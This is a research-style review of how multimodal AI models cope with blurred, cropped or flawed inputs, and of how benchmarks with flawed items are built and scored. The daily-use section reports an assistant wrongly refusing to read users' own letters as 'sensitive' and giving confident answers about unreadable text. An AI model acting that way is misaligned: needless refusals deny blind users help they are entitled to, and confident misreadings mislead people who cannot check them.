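| Any quality problem | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
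| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Blur and bad framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
| Blur, bad framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |

GPT-4.1 failed on about one in 70 clear photos and one in four poor ones, although people could still tell what the product was in the poor photos. Nearly 60% of the poor photos had more than one fault, which made failure more likely. In a statistical model that separated the effects of the faults, blur was the most harmful, followed by framing and then rotation. Photos that were too dark or too bright were too rare to analyse.

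The faults tend to make small print unreadable before large print. Llama got only "Lemon Head" from a blurred box of Chewy Lemonhead & Friends sweets. Cropping can be less damaging when a model recognises the rest of the package. GPT-4.1 and Gemini, for example, identified Tide Pods from "Tid" and "DS". But none of the four models recognised a badly framed Sprite Zero.

The clear and poor photos show different products, so these losses don't cleanly measure the effect of damage. The grading also treats a cautious caption such as "a can of beans" as no better than one with the wrong brand, though the difference matters a great deal to a user. In the survey that accompanied the test, 86 blind and low-vision people rated missing details as the most frequent error. But one respondent described an app that mistook canned pears for canned peaches, to which her husband is severely allergic. More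 than 45% said they relied mostly or almost always on AI to read medicine labels, and more than half checked product captions with a sighted person rarely or less.

### Which kinds of damage still matter

The four models in that test date from 2024 and 2025. The evidence on newer models comes mainly from documents, diagrams and artificially damaged inputs, and it shows much smaller losses in performance on some tasks.

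Documents are the clearest case. PureDocBench tests how well models transcribe text, formulas and tables from 1,475 pages in three versions: clean, digitally damaged, and physically recaptured, as when someone photographs a printout. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) gives results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) adds Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Model | Clean | Digitally damaged | Recaptured |
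|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.2 | 71.7 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 80.0 | 79.1 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0 | 69.3 | 72.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by more than 12 points when the page was recaptured, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's did not fall. In *Real5-OmniDocBench* (2026), which recaptures a different set of pages in five ways, Gemini 3 Pro scored between 88.9 and 89.5 whether the page was scanned flat, warped, photographed from a screen, unevenly lit or skewed. Low resolution has also become less of a problem for some models. According to *VAREX* (2026), cutting the resolution of a form to a quarter lowered the scores of Gemini models by 1.7 to 3.5 points, compared with 29 for the older GPT-4o and about 40 for several open models.

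How much blur hurts a model depends on the task. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), a November test, Gemini 3.8 Flash copied 167 of 170 clean diagrams exactly and did just as well under the stronger of two blurs. Compression did more harm, but the model copied fewer diagrams at a moderate setting (153) than at a harsher one (160). In *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash operated devices from images, and strong blur reduced its success rate from 55.0% to 38.5%. Compression and covering part of the image did less harm. When the same model had to name fonts in *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026), blur lowered its score by 17.3 points and compression by 10.2. Blur removes the fine strokes that distinguish fonts but leaves the boxes and arrows of a diagram recognizable.

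*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), the most systematic comparison, tested smaller open models on images from MMBench and MMMU-Pro with 49 kinds of damage, most of them at three strengths. How bad an image looked was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell. On MMBench, severe darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while a mild "glass" blur lowered it by 8.1. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from distortions and from resampling, which recalculates an image's pixels at a new size. Turning the image upside down lowered accuracy more than 39 of the 42 adjustable kinds of damage did at full strength. Software that rescales photos badly before the model receives them could therefore reduce accuracy more than dim lighting does.

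A small loss on a damaged image does not prove that a model copes well, because many benchmark questions hardly need the image. Saxena and colleagues therefore divide the loss by what the image had contributed:

$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{A_{\text{image}} - A_{\text{damaged}}}{A_{\text{image}} - A_{\text{blind}}} \times 100\%.$$

The worst damage lowered the score of Molmo2-8B, one of the open models, by 33.9 points on MMBench and 5.6 on MMMU-Pro. Images had added 48.4 points on MMBench but only 7.4 on MMMU-Pro, so by the relative measure the worst damage removed a similar share of the benefit on both, 70% on MMBench and 76% on MMMU-Pro. The MMMU-Pro figure is rough, since the worst of 133 results on about 530 questions is partly bad luck.

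*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) tested several models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Proprietary models did best overall, but high accuracy on clean images did not guarantee robustness to flawed ones. Performance dropped more on charts, tables and geometry diagrams than on ordinary text. Someone choosing a model for photographed receipts or homework would learn more from a test on such photos than from the model's overall ranking.

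### Assistants in daily use

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) examines questions that users chose themselves, whereas in a test the researchers choose them. Twenty blind and low-vision people spent two weeks in late 2024 with an app that used GPT-4o. The app described each photo in a sentence and then let them ask questions about it. The participants made 551 entries and asked 626 questions, on topics such as medicine doses, cooking times, clothes and boarding gates.

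The opening descriptions were excellent, with no invented details in 91.8% of them. The answers were much worse. The researchers judged that 549 of the questions were answerable from the photo, and the app's replies to those broke down as follows:

- 56.6% were fully correct, and another 6.4% were incomplete but contained nothing false.
- 22.2% contained false information.
- 10.8% were refusals.
- The remainder ignored the question or failed for technical reasons.

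About one question in eight was unanswerable, a much lower share than in the original VizWiz data. The app's share of fully satisfactory responses would be between 50%, if it handled none of those questions properly, and 62%, if it handled all of them properly. The true figure is probably nearer 50%, since the researchers observed that the app gave confident-sounding answers when text was unreadable instead of declining.

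The refusals were false abstentions, because the photos contained the answers. Nearly half involved text, which the model usually refused to read because it treated the text as sensitive. It did this inconsistently: one participant got a full transcript of a letter about his salary, while others could not get names or addresses from their own mail. These refusals have little to do with whether the model can read a photo, and a benchmark without private letters would miss them.

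Participants nevertheless rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 4.13. Low ratings usually came when someone could check the answer. One participant asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould, and the app found none, but a friend nearby could see it. High ratings from people who cannot check the answers are weak evidence of accuracy. The study is also limited because all the participants were experienced users and the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on the app alone.

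Models' accuracy shows a similar drop on medical photographs from outside public test sets. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 5,811 hospital cases in which clinicians had sent photos to dermatologists for advice. A model was counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among its top three. GPT-4.1 was correct on between 32% and 49% of cases in three public collections, but on only 24.7% of the hospital cases when it had the photos alone. Adding the referring clinician's notes raised the figure to 38.9%, though incomplete or mistaken notes could also mislead the model.

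Photo quality is only one possible cause. Severe conditions made up 44% of the hospital cases and less than 20% of the public ones, and most models did worse on severe cases. The task matters at least as much. In *Evaluation of multimodal large language models for psoriasis diagnosis*, ChatGPT-5 was right about 93.1% of 303 standardised clinic photos, but it only had to tell psoriasis from conditions that resemble it. That figure is a very poor guide to AI's accuracy on the hospital cases.

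### Observed use and constructed tests

Ye, Counts and colleagues (2026), in *From Images to Tasks*, studied 42,617 image conversations with Microsoft Copilot and 23,413 with ChatGPT, from 2024 and early 2025, and compared the Copilot sample with the tasks in 253 benchmarks. Recognising something and reasoning about it made up about three times as large a share of benchmark tasks as of conversations. Writing code from an image made up less than a tenth as large a share of benchmark tasks as of conversations, and longer writing that draws on knowledge made up about a fifth as large a share. Two annotators checked 200 conversations and judged that only 30% needed the image. Many users had sent a screenshot of text or code to avoid typing it.

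Such records are much less useful for judging whether the replies were good. For privacy, Ye and colleagues worked from summaries of at most 50 words and never saw the images, so they could not tell which photos were blurred or which questions contained a false assumption. Even full transcripts don't include correct answers, so Gonzalez Penuela's team had to judge hundreds of replies by hand, and Choi's team relied on the answers accepted on the forum.

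The conversations researchers collect also depend on who takes part. VisionArena, which Ye and colleagues cite, contains 230,000 conversations from a platform for evaluating models, where people may ask questions they would not ask in everyday use. The conversations used in *MMRC* (2025) came from a campus service with 354 users, mostly students and staff.

Constructed tests are better for finding causes. When researchers blur a diagram and change nothing else, the blur explains any consistent drop in scores, whereas the hospital cases differed from the public ones in severity, photography and much else. Researchers can also include dangerous or rare situations as often as they want. But artificial damage may not resemble the damage a camera causes. The digital damage in PureDocBench lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 2.4 points, a fifth of the reduction from physical recapture.

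Synthetic damage appears more reliable for ranking models than for predicting how much their performance will drop. *SnapBench* (2026), which tests searching with phone photos and questions, compared 16 models on synthetically damaged inputs and on 200 damaged uploads from real users. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean the same order. A developer could use synthetic damage to choose between models but would need real uploads to estimate how often the chosen model will fail.

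Even real uploads don't include the questions and photos people have given up sending. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, about half of the respondents leaned towards human help when looking for a product in a shop, and more than half did so when safety mattered most. An assistant's records can look better because its users take the hard questions elsewhere.

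## How are tests with flawed inputs built?

Researchers build most tests with flawed inputs by damaging a sound item on purpose, so that they know what the flaw is and what a good response would be. They can write a new request for the image, change the question, change the evidence, or generate the whole scene in a simulator. Four benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 illustrate these methods, although some combine two.

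### One jar of honey

Suppose a user photographs an unopened jar of honey. The label reads "340 g" and the lid reads "12 oz", which is the same weight. The user asks, "A cake takes 170 g of honey. How many cakes can I make with this jar?" The answer is two. Each method turns this photo and question into a different flawed test item.

| Method | Image | Request | Flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (sound original) | The photo | "A cake takes 170 g of honey. How many cakes can I make with this jar?" | None |
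| Draft a new request | The photo | "Is the spoon next to the honey clean?" | There is no spoon |
| Plant an error | The photo | "This jar holds 680 g and a cake takes 170 g. How many cakes can I make?" | The label disagrees |
| Remove the evidence | The photo with the label and lid blacked out | The original question | Nobody can read the weight |
| Simulate a pair | A computer-generated kitchen with a bag of flour in front of the jar | The original question | The flour hides the weight |

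The test should also include the original as a control item, which is a sound version of a flawed item. Control items show whether a model objects only when it should. A model should get credit for declining to count cakes when the label is blacked out only if it can count them when the label is readable. For the simulated pair, the control item is the same computer-generated kitchen without the flour, because a real photo would differ in other ways too.

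Small mistakes can make these items invalid. If the planted weight were 500 g, the jar would still make two cakes, and many people would answer without mentioning the discrepancy. If the editor blacked out the label but forgot the lid, a model could convert the 12 ounces printed there to grams, answer correctly, and still be marked wrong.

### Drafting a new request

RUMS, which Yan and colleagues published in 2025, has four categories of flaw: missing objects, ambiguous references, contradictions and impossible tasks. The team built the first two as follows:

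1. They chose photos from public datasets. For missing objects, these showed homes and offices. For ambiguous references, they kept photos with two to four objects of the same kind, none more than twice as large as another, so that no object was the obvious choice.
2. o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, drafted a request. For a missing object, it had to pick something that would normally belong in the scene but was not visible. A photo of a bare stove might produce "Tell me the condition of the frying pan that's on the front-left burner." The request could not hint that anything was wrong.
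3. o1 also evaluated each draft against written criteria and sent it back with comments until it passed.
4. People checked the request against the image and kept it only if the flaw was unstated and clear without being trivial.

For contradictions, o1 wrote requests about existing screenshots, mostly of web pages. The screenshots came from an earlier benchmark, where the group had already planted conflicts such as two brand names for one lipstick. For impossible tasks, the task came before the image. A model proposed a task and described a scene, people checked the pair, and GPT-4o drew the scene. In one description, a bulky sofa is in front of a doorway too narrow for it.

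| Category | Proposals | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | 300 | 142 | 47% |
| Ambiguous reference | 500 | 82 | 16% |
| Contradiction | 543 | 272 | 50% |
| Impossible task | 250 | 158 | 63% |
| Total | 1,593 | 654 | 41% |

Ambiguous references probably had the lowest yield because people resolve most ambiguity without asking. The criteria for o1 include two warnings about this: someone told to peel "the banana" when there are two would just take one, and someone told to blow out "the candle" on a birthday cake would blow out all of them. "Bring me my coffee mug" is a better test because the mugs belong to different people.

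The criteria for missing objects and contradictions do not include what a sensible person would do, and some of the requests suggest that they should. Two of the contradiction items concern the range of years in a shop's copyright notice or website footer, which few customers would care about. One published example of an impossible task is serving soup from a boiling pot with no oven gloves in sight, though many cooks would use the handles or a tea towel.

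The wording of the requests is another weakness. The first 100 items in Yan and colleagues' dataset are all contradictions, and every one begins with "Using all information shown in the image". Shoppers do not write like that, and the phrase hints at a conflict by encouraging a model to compare different parts of the page. A few requests contain stronger hints, such as the word "actual" in a question about the number of speeds on a bicycle and "accurate" in one about a product's weight. In another, the user wants steps for keeping fish, bread and fruit fresh in a file cabinet, which a model could object to without looking at the page.

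RUMS has no unflawed requests as controls, so a model that objected to every request in a suitable way would get full marks. The suite also includes a yes/no question about each flaw, such as whether the page contains a contradiction, but the right answer is the same throughout each category, so a model that always answered yes would score 100% on contradictions. Adding unflawed requests about the same images would fix both problems.

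GPT-4o drew all of the RUMS images of impossible tasks and is also one of the models tested on it. It might exaggerate obstacles that it recognises easily, or it might draw a doorway too wide to be an obstacle and fail to detect the mistake. This could raise or lower its score in that category, making the score hard to compare with those of other models. Staged photographs, or images from a model outside the test, would avoid the problem.

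### Planting an error in a sound question

In *Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) put errors into the questions and left the images unchanged. Their benchmark, ISEval, uses illustrated maths problems from two existing collections, MathVision and MathVista. They gave GPT-4o a problem and a worked example of one type of error. GPT-4o rewrote the problem to contain that error, and recorded the false statement and why it caused trouble. People reviewed the results until they had 300 problems for each of seven error types.

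| Type of error | What the worked example does |
|---|---|
| Unclear reference | Describes groups of three and four balls, then takes away "one group" |
| Bad wording | Has a car travel "for 60 m and 2 hours" instead of at 60 km/h for 2 hours |
| Misused term | Gives a square a radius of 10 cm |
| Irrelevant detail | Adds the price of pens and the shop's address to a question about pencils |
| Missing condition | Gives the ratio of a rectangle's sides but no length, then requests its area |
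| Conflicting conditions | Makes a garden both 12 m and 14 m long |
| Faulty reasoning | Includes a wrong calculation of the area of a garden path |

Each of the 2,100 problems appears in two prompt versions, making 4,200 inputs. One version contains only the flawed problem and measures spontaneous detection. The other adds an instruction to check the premises for errors and measures guided detection. Because the flaw is identical in both, a consistent difference in scores must come from the instruction. Yang and colleagues do not report how many rewrites the reviewers rejected.

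The items with irrelevant details are not really flawed. Five pencils at $2 each cost $10 whatever the pens cost, so a sensible person would just answer the question. According to GPT-4o's instructions, the added details do not change the solution. These items make up a seventh of the set, so a model that ignored every irrelevant detail and caught every genuine error would score only 86%.

Some problems with missing conditions may also be answerable. ISEval's definition of a missing condition includes information that is absent from the text but present in the image, so a model could read a missing length off the image and answer correctly. The instructions given to GPT-4o conflict with this definition because they require that the image not reveal the missing information. It is unclear which standard the reviewers applied.

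Yang and colleagues treat four of the seven types, 1,200 problems, as conflicts between the text and the image. But for conflicting conditions, GPT-4o could make two statements in the text contradict each other, as long as the image supported neither. A missing number doesn't contradict the image either. Any finding from these problems about whether models rely on text or images is therefore based partly on problems where the image has no bearing on the flaw.

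Some of the worked examples contain accidental errors. The garden with two lengths is 8 m wide in the original problem and 5 m wide in the rewritten one, although only the length was supposed to change. In the example of faulty reasoning, a path 1 m wide runs along the perimeter of a garden measuring 10 m by 4 m. The path's area is $12 \times 6 - 10 \times 4 = 32$ square metres if it lies outside the garden, or $10 \times 4 - 8 \times 2 = 24$ if it lies inside. The original wording fits both, so the problem was underspecified before the deliberate error was added. GPT-4o had to follow these examples, though reviewers may have caught similar errors in the final set.

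The planted errors often differ from the ones people make. Someone might confuse the radius of a circle with its diameter, but hardly anyone would refer to the radius of a square. A text-only model could spot that second mistake, so such items are a weak test of vision. GPT-4o, which wrote the errors, is again among the tested models.

ISEval has no control items either, though the unaltered problems already exist and would be easy to add. They would also show which problems a model can solve without the flaws.

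### Removing or corrupting the evidence

A request can also become unanswerable because the evidence is missing. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) built the MM-AQA benchmark from science, medical and engineering questions in MMMU and from MMLongBench-Doc, a set of questions about long documents. MM-AQA came out in April 2026 and has 1,137 answerable and 942 unanswerable items.

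The team used 22 transformations, 13 for MMMU and nine for the documents, and matched them to the questions because some questions do not need their image. In one MMMU problem, the top of a 25-foot ladder slides down a wall at one foot per second, and the question is how fast the bottom moves when it is 7 feet from the wall. The text contains every number needed for the answer, $24/7$ or about 3.4 feet per second, so a model could solve it with the picture blacked out.

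The construction has five steps:

1. Classify the question. For MMMU, a model judges whether the image is decorative, helpful, essential or the only source of information. For documents, simple rules look for phrases such as "how many" or "highest".
2. Choose a transformation. Software scores how well each one suits the question and cuts the score by 95% for a serious mismatch, such as masking a decorative image. Among the suitable ones, it prefers the category used least so far.
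3. Apply it. The image may lose at least 70% of its area to black rectangles, or become 15 times darker. In a document, half of the relevant pages may disappear while the other half lose half their content.
4. Have two models judge the result separately. If both find it unanswerable, it stays. If both answer it and justify their answers, the software rejects it and tries again, up to five times. If they disagree, people decide.
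5. Have three human annotators check a sample of 200 items from each of the two sources.

When a question barely depends on its image, the text is rewritten and the image is left intact. This is the case for 113 of the 253 unanswerable MMMU items, which makes them more similar to ISEval's items than to the example of the blacked-out honey jar.

Madhusudhan and colleagues discarded 12% of the MMMU items and 17% of the document items. Corrupted document evidence had the highest rejection rate, at 22%. The team's first changes to numbers were so small that the original answer could still be inferred from the context, so they increased the changes to between 20% and 50%.

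Larger changes create a different problem. If an editor changes "340 g" to "510 g" on both the label and the lid of the honey jar, the photo no longer shows the true weight, but it still supports a clear answer of three cakes. A model that gave this answer would have read the photo correctly. MM-AQA partly guards against this by altering most of the numbers on a page and erasing random words, so the page looks damaged. Whether an item is unanswerable then depends on whether a careful reader could tell that the numbers left on the page are wrong.

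The paper gives two different results for its human check. It says that annotators confirmed every accepted item in the sample, and also that they confirmed 98%. If 98% is correct, about 19 of the 942 items labeled unanswerable would have an answer. An error that small would hardly affect a comparison between models.

The model check is more troubling because, as Madhusudhan and colleagues acknowledge, the checkers belong to the same model family as the models later tested. If both checkers mistakenly answer an unanswerable item, the software rejects it as though it were answerable. The remaining items will therefore tend to have flaws that such models can recognise when told to look for them. That would make the benchmark easier for related models and exaggerate the difference between what they notice when prompted and what they notice unprompted. Humans review the items on which the checkers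 disagree and a sample of the rest, but this cannot recover every item that both checkers got wrong.

Editing also leaves traces that almost never appear in real photos, such as 20 black rectangles. Real photos suffer from glare, thumbs and bad framing. Since the answerable items have no rectangles, a model could do well by declining to answer whenever an image contained one, without working out what the rectangle hid. Control items with rectangles over parts of the image irrelevant to the question would expose this strategy.

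The rewritten questions can be as artificial as the edited images. After rewriting, the ladder problem involves a telescoping ladder, an equipment log and a second image, and is more than twice as long as the original, although the stated limit was 120%. Another rewritten problem, about the strength of a concrete foundation, allows two standard ways of choosing the critical section. MM-AQA treats it as unanswerable because the two give different results. An engineer would probably calculate both and explain the difference, which is more useful than declining to answer.

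### Simulating matched pairs

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) built *TRAPSBench* by generating both versions of each scene in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, instead of editing. The benchmark was released in August 2026 and has 1,404 pairs. In a control video, a ball might roll down a ramp or a row of dominoes might fall, and the viewer sees how it ends. The flawed version has a single change that makes the question unanswerable. The simulator records what happened, so nobody has to label the outcome.

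In 202 pairs, a solid wall hides the place where the outcome occurs. In another 500, the video stops before the outcome. The remaining 702 pairs keep the original video but change the question, either to ask for something the video cannot show or to include a false premise, such as a ball of a colour that does not exist. Only half of the pairs test whether a model notices missing visual evidence. The other half are a useful comparison because they use the same scenes but put the flaw in the question. Some of the published results cover only 450 of the 500 pairs with a false premise.

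A simulated wall is part of the scene from the start, whereas editing a photo can leave artefacts that reveal the change. Newly generated scenes also cannot have been in a model's training data, while public videos may have been. Pramono and colleagues also considered AI video generators, but these often break the laws of physics, which would make the correct answer hard to determine.

Stopping a video early does not always make the outcome unknowable, since anyone can predict where a ball on a smooth slope is going. The 500 shortened videos therefore use systems in which tiny differences decide the result: balls falling through pegs, tumbling dice and seesaws. To see why this works, imagine that each bounce off a peg doubles the uncertainty about a ball's position. After $n$ bounces, an initial uncertainty of $\delta_0$ has grown to

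$$\delta_n = 2^n \delta_0.$$

An error of 1 mm in the ball's position doubles with each bounce and reaches 64 mm after six, enough to put the ball in the wrong bucket. A model that could locate the ball ten times as precisely could predict only about three more bounces, because $2^{3.3} \approx 10$. Sharper vision will not help much if many bounces remain when the video stops, but the outcome may be predictable if only one or two remain. The label "unanswerable" therefore depends on where the researchers cut the video and on how well the viewer can see.

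Although the pairs contain no editing traces, a model could still learn to respond to the change itself, declining whenever a large wall appears or a video ends abruptly. A wall that hides nothing important would make a good additional control. The control videos can also fail because models receive a limited number of frames. If those frames miss a crucial moment, a question meant to be answerable becomes unanswerable.

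The main limitation is the narrow range of material. Of the 500 shortened videos, 400 show either a seesaw or a tumbling die. All the scenes involve rigid objects in a clean, simulated world, which Pramono and colleagues describe as an easier test than real video. They list fluids, soft objects and real footage as future work. Some of the flawed questions are also odd, such as one about the weight of a colour.

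### Collecting flawed inputs instead

Real inputs avoid odd wording and editing traces. When a blind user's photo leaves the label out of frame, the flaw is natural and the question is one the user wanted answered. Natural flaws may also be harder to spot. To estimate how well an expert would do on MM-AQA, Madhusudhan and colleagues assumed, without testing any people, that the expert would recognise 98.5% of the unanswerable items, partly because they considered the flaws more obvious than those in VizWiz, a collection of blind users' questions.

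The drawback of using photos from real users is that nobody knows the right answer in advance. If a researcher blacks out the weight on a honey jar, the original photo still shows that it was 340 g. But there is no such original for a blurred photo sent by a user, so annotators have to decide whether anyone could read the label, and they may disagree. Even with ten answers per question, as in VizWiz, we can't be sure what someone with sharper eyesight could read.

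Collected inputs rarely come with control items either. The user took only one photo, so there is no clear photo of the same jar from the same angle. Filtering the collection for cleaner labels can also make it less natural, as happened with the Korean forum questions in HAERAE-Vision.

The table compares the four construction methods with collection. The VizWiz figure is 28.63% of its 31,173 questions.

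| Method and benchmark | Flawed items | Control items | Source of the label | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a request: RUMS | 654 | None | People check each item | Unnatural wording and trivial flaws |
| Planting an error: ISEval | 2,100, each in two prompt versions | None | People check each item | Errors that do not affect the answer |
| Removing evidence: MM-AQA | 942 | 1,137 | Two models, with people checking disagreements and a sample | Editing traces and related checkers |
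| Simulating pairs: TRAPSBench | 1,404 | One per pair | The simulator and the design of the pair | Narrow, artificial scenes |
| Collecting inputs: VizWiz | About 8,900 | None matched | Ten crowd workers per question | Uncertain labels |

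## How should a response to a flawed input be scored?

On tests without control items, such as ISEval and RUMS, a model that objects to everything gets full marks. More careful grading can't fix this, but adding controls can. Researchers then need a way to combine a model's results on the two kinds of item. They also have to decide which replies count as objections and whether letting a harmless mistake pass counts as an error.

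### Three imaginary models

Suppose three models take a test with 100 flawed items, for which the right response is to abstain, and 100 control items. The first model answers everything and gets 80 of the controls right. The second abstains on everything. The third abstains on 70 of the flawed items but only 5 of the controls, and it answers 75 of the other controls correctly and 20 incorrectly.

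The third model is the only one that anybody would want to use, but it would come second if the test had only flawed items or only controls. On flawed items alone, the models would score 0%, 100% and 70%, and the second would come first because it never answers anything. On controls alone, as in a curated benchmark, they would score 80%, 0% and 75%, and the first would come first even though it never notices a flaw.

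The two main measures that Yang and colleagues use in ISEval cover flawed items only. If a model points out $N_S$ of the $N$ errors without the instruction to check the premises and $N_G$ with it, then

$$\text{spontaneous detection rate} = \frac{N_S}{N}, \qquad \text{guided detection rate} = \frac{N_G}{N}.$$

The guided rate especially needs controls, because an instruction to look for errors can make a model flag sound inputs too. TRAPSBench, which has controls, shows the problem. When Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, was prompted to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, its abstention rate rose from 43% to 76% on flawed items and from 3% to 26% on controls. Without the controls, this would look like a gain of 33 points, but the gap between the two rates grew by only about 11.

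### Combining the two kinds of item

Madhusudhan and colleagues sort replies into five groups. On answerable items, a model can be right ($TP$), be wrong ($FP$) or abstain ($FN$). On unanswerable items, it can abstain ($TN$) or answer anyway ($AU$). They report accuracy on each kind of item separately:

$$A_{\text{answerable}} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}, \qquad A_{\text{unanswerable}} = \frac{TN}{TN+AU}.$$

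They also report the overall abstention rate, which is $FN + TN$ divided by the number of items. The two accuracies are the clearest summary of a model's behaviour, but they don't produce a ranking when two models are each better on one of them. The table compares several ways to combine the accuracies. It adds a fourth imaginary model, which abstains on a random half of all items and otherwise answers like the first model, with 40 controls right and 10 wrong.

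| Measure | Always answers | Always abstains | Discriminates | Abstains at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on answerable items | 80% | 0% | 75% | 40% |
| Accuracy on unanswerable items | 0% | 100% | 70% | 50% |
| Simple average | 40% | 50% | 72.5% | 45% |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Dual accuracy | 0% | 0% | 45% to 70% | About 20% |
| Adapted Matthews coefficient | Undefined | Undefined | 0.53 | −0.10 |
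| PECS | 0 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |

The simple average gives half marks to a model that always refuses. *Dr. No* uses a harmonic mean to summarise the balance between answering and abstaining. For two rates $a$ and $d$, this is $2ad/(a+d)$, which is zero if either rate is zero. But the harmonic mean still gives 0.44 to the model that abstains at random, whose abstentions give the user no information.

Dual accuracy, from Miyai and colleagues, counts a pair of items only if the model handles both the original and its flawed version. The third model's dual accuracy can't be calculated from its separate rates on the two versions, because it depends on how much the successes overlap. It could reach 70% if the model tends to recognise the flaw in the same questions it can otherwise answer, and could be as low as 45% if not.

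Miyai and colleagues also ask each multiple-choice question several times with the options in rotated order, and the model has to get every rotation right. Suppose a model has an independent 95% chance of success on each of four rotations of the original question and three of the version with an option deleted. It would pass only $0.95^7$, or about 70%, of the pairs. A low dual accuracy can therefore come from inconsistency as well as from missed flaws.

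The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely two yes/no variables match, from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Here the variables are whether the item was answerable and whether the model answered it. Madhusudhan and colleagues adapt the formula so that a wrong answer to an answerable item counts as the same kind of error as an answer to an unanswerable one:

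$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - (FP+AU)\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP+AU)(TP+FN)(TN+FP+AU)(TN+FN)}}.$$

For the third model this gives

$$\frac{75 \times 70 - 50 \times 5}{\sqrt{125 \times 80 \times 120 \times 75}} \approx 0.53.$$

The first two models have no score, because the denominator is zero.

Random abstention scores zero on average with the ordinary MCC but less than zero with the adapted version, because wrong answers to answerable items count against the model. Madhusudhan and colleagues list 0.000 for random abstention, but their formula and rates give about −0.23 on the part of MM-AQA that comes from MMMU. A negative score can therefore still be better than chance. One method in their comparison sampled ten answers and abstained unless a majority agreed, and it scored −0.109 on that part. Its abstention rates, calculated from the published figures, were 17% on the unanswerable items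 and about 12% on the answerable ones, so it distinguished slightly between the two.

The MCC also depends on the proportion of flawed items. If the test had 10 flawed items instead of 100 and the third model behaved the same way, its score would fall from 0.53 to 0.24.

### How PECS works

Pramono and colleagues introduced the Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score (PECS) with TRAPSBench. It does not depend on the mix of items, and it gives zero to all three of the useless strategies in the table:

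$$\text{PECS} = A \times \max(0,\; R - F).$$

$A$ is the share of controls that the model answers correctly, $R$ is the share of flawed items on which it abstains, and $F$ is the share of controls on which it abstains. The difference $R - F$ is Youden's J statistic, a measure proposed for rating diagnostic tests. It is zero for any model that abstains at the same rate on flawed items and controls.

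GPT-5 Pro answered 72% of the controls correctly. It abstained on 18% of the flawed items and 0.7% of the controls, so

$$0.72 \times (0.18 - 0.007) \approx 0.125.$$

Pramono and colleagues calculate PECS separately for four datasets and then average the results. GPT-5 Pro scored 0.076, 0.207, 0.079 and 0.142, which gives the published score of 0.126. Multiplying the model's average rates gives nearly the same result here, but the two methods can differ. A model with perfect accuracy and no discrimination on one dataset, and the reverse on another, would score zero on both, while multiplying its average rates would give $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Averaging the scores also gives the four datasets equal weight, although the smallest has 202 pairs and the largest 500.

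Subtracting $F$ can lower a score substantially. The open model Qwen3-VL 8B wrongly abstained on 29% of the controls in one dataset when given a prompt that encouraged abstention. Its PECS on that dataset was 0.208, but it would have been 0.328 without the subtraction.

PECS may penalize false abstentions too harshly, because each one lowers $A$ as well as raising $F$. A model that caught every flaw, abstained on 10% of the controls and answered the rest correctly would have a PECS of $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, compared with a dual accuracy of 90%. PECS also doesn't show why a model did badly. Gemma 4 E4B answered only 47% of the controls correctly but has a higher score than GPT-5 Pro, at 0.160, because it abstained on more of the flawed items. Anyone choosing between the two would need to see $A$, $R$ and $F$ as well as the product.

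None of these scores depends on how common flawed inputs are in actual use. If a share $f$ of inputs is flawed, the first imaginary model responds properly to $0.8(1-f)$ of inputs and the third to $0.75(1-f) + 0.7f$. The two are equal when $f$ is about 6.7%, and below that the first model, which never notices a flaw, gives more proper responses. But this comparison treats a needless refusal and a misleading answer as equally bad, when for many users one is worse than the other.

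### Deciding what a reply means

All of these formulas can be applied only after the replies have been sorted. MM-AQA uses the simplest method, which is to have software search each reply for phrases that signal abstention. This needs few resources and is repeatable, but it can misclassify replies. It can count an answer as an abstention, as with "I can't determine the weight from the label, but the lid says 12 oz, so you can make two cakes." It can also miss an abstention such as "Part of the label is covered, so could you send another photo?", which may contain none of the listed phrases.

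Miyai and colleagues scored the easy cases by text matching and passed the rest to GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they had deleted the correct option, they accepted "none of the above", a statement that the model could not answer, or the deleted answer itself. Accepting the deleted answer is sensible, since a model that names it has not chosen one of the wrong options. Scores also depend on the format of the question. When they added "None of the above" to the options and told models to reply with a letter, LLaVA-1.5's dual accuracy on these questions rose from 0.6% to 38.8%.

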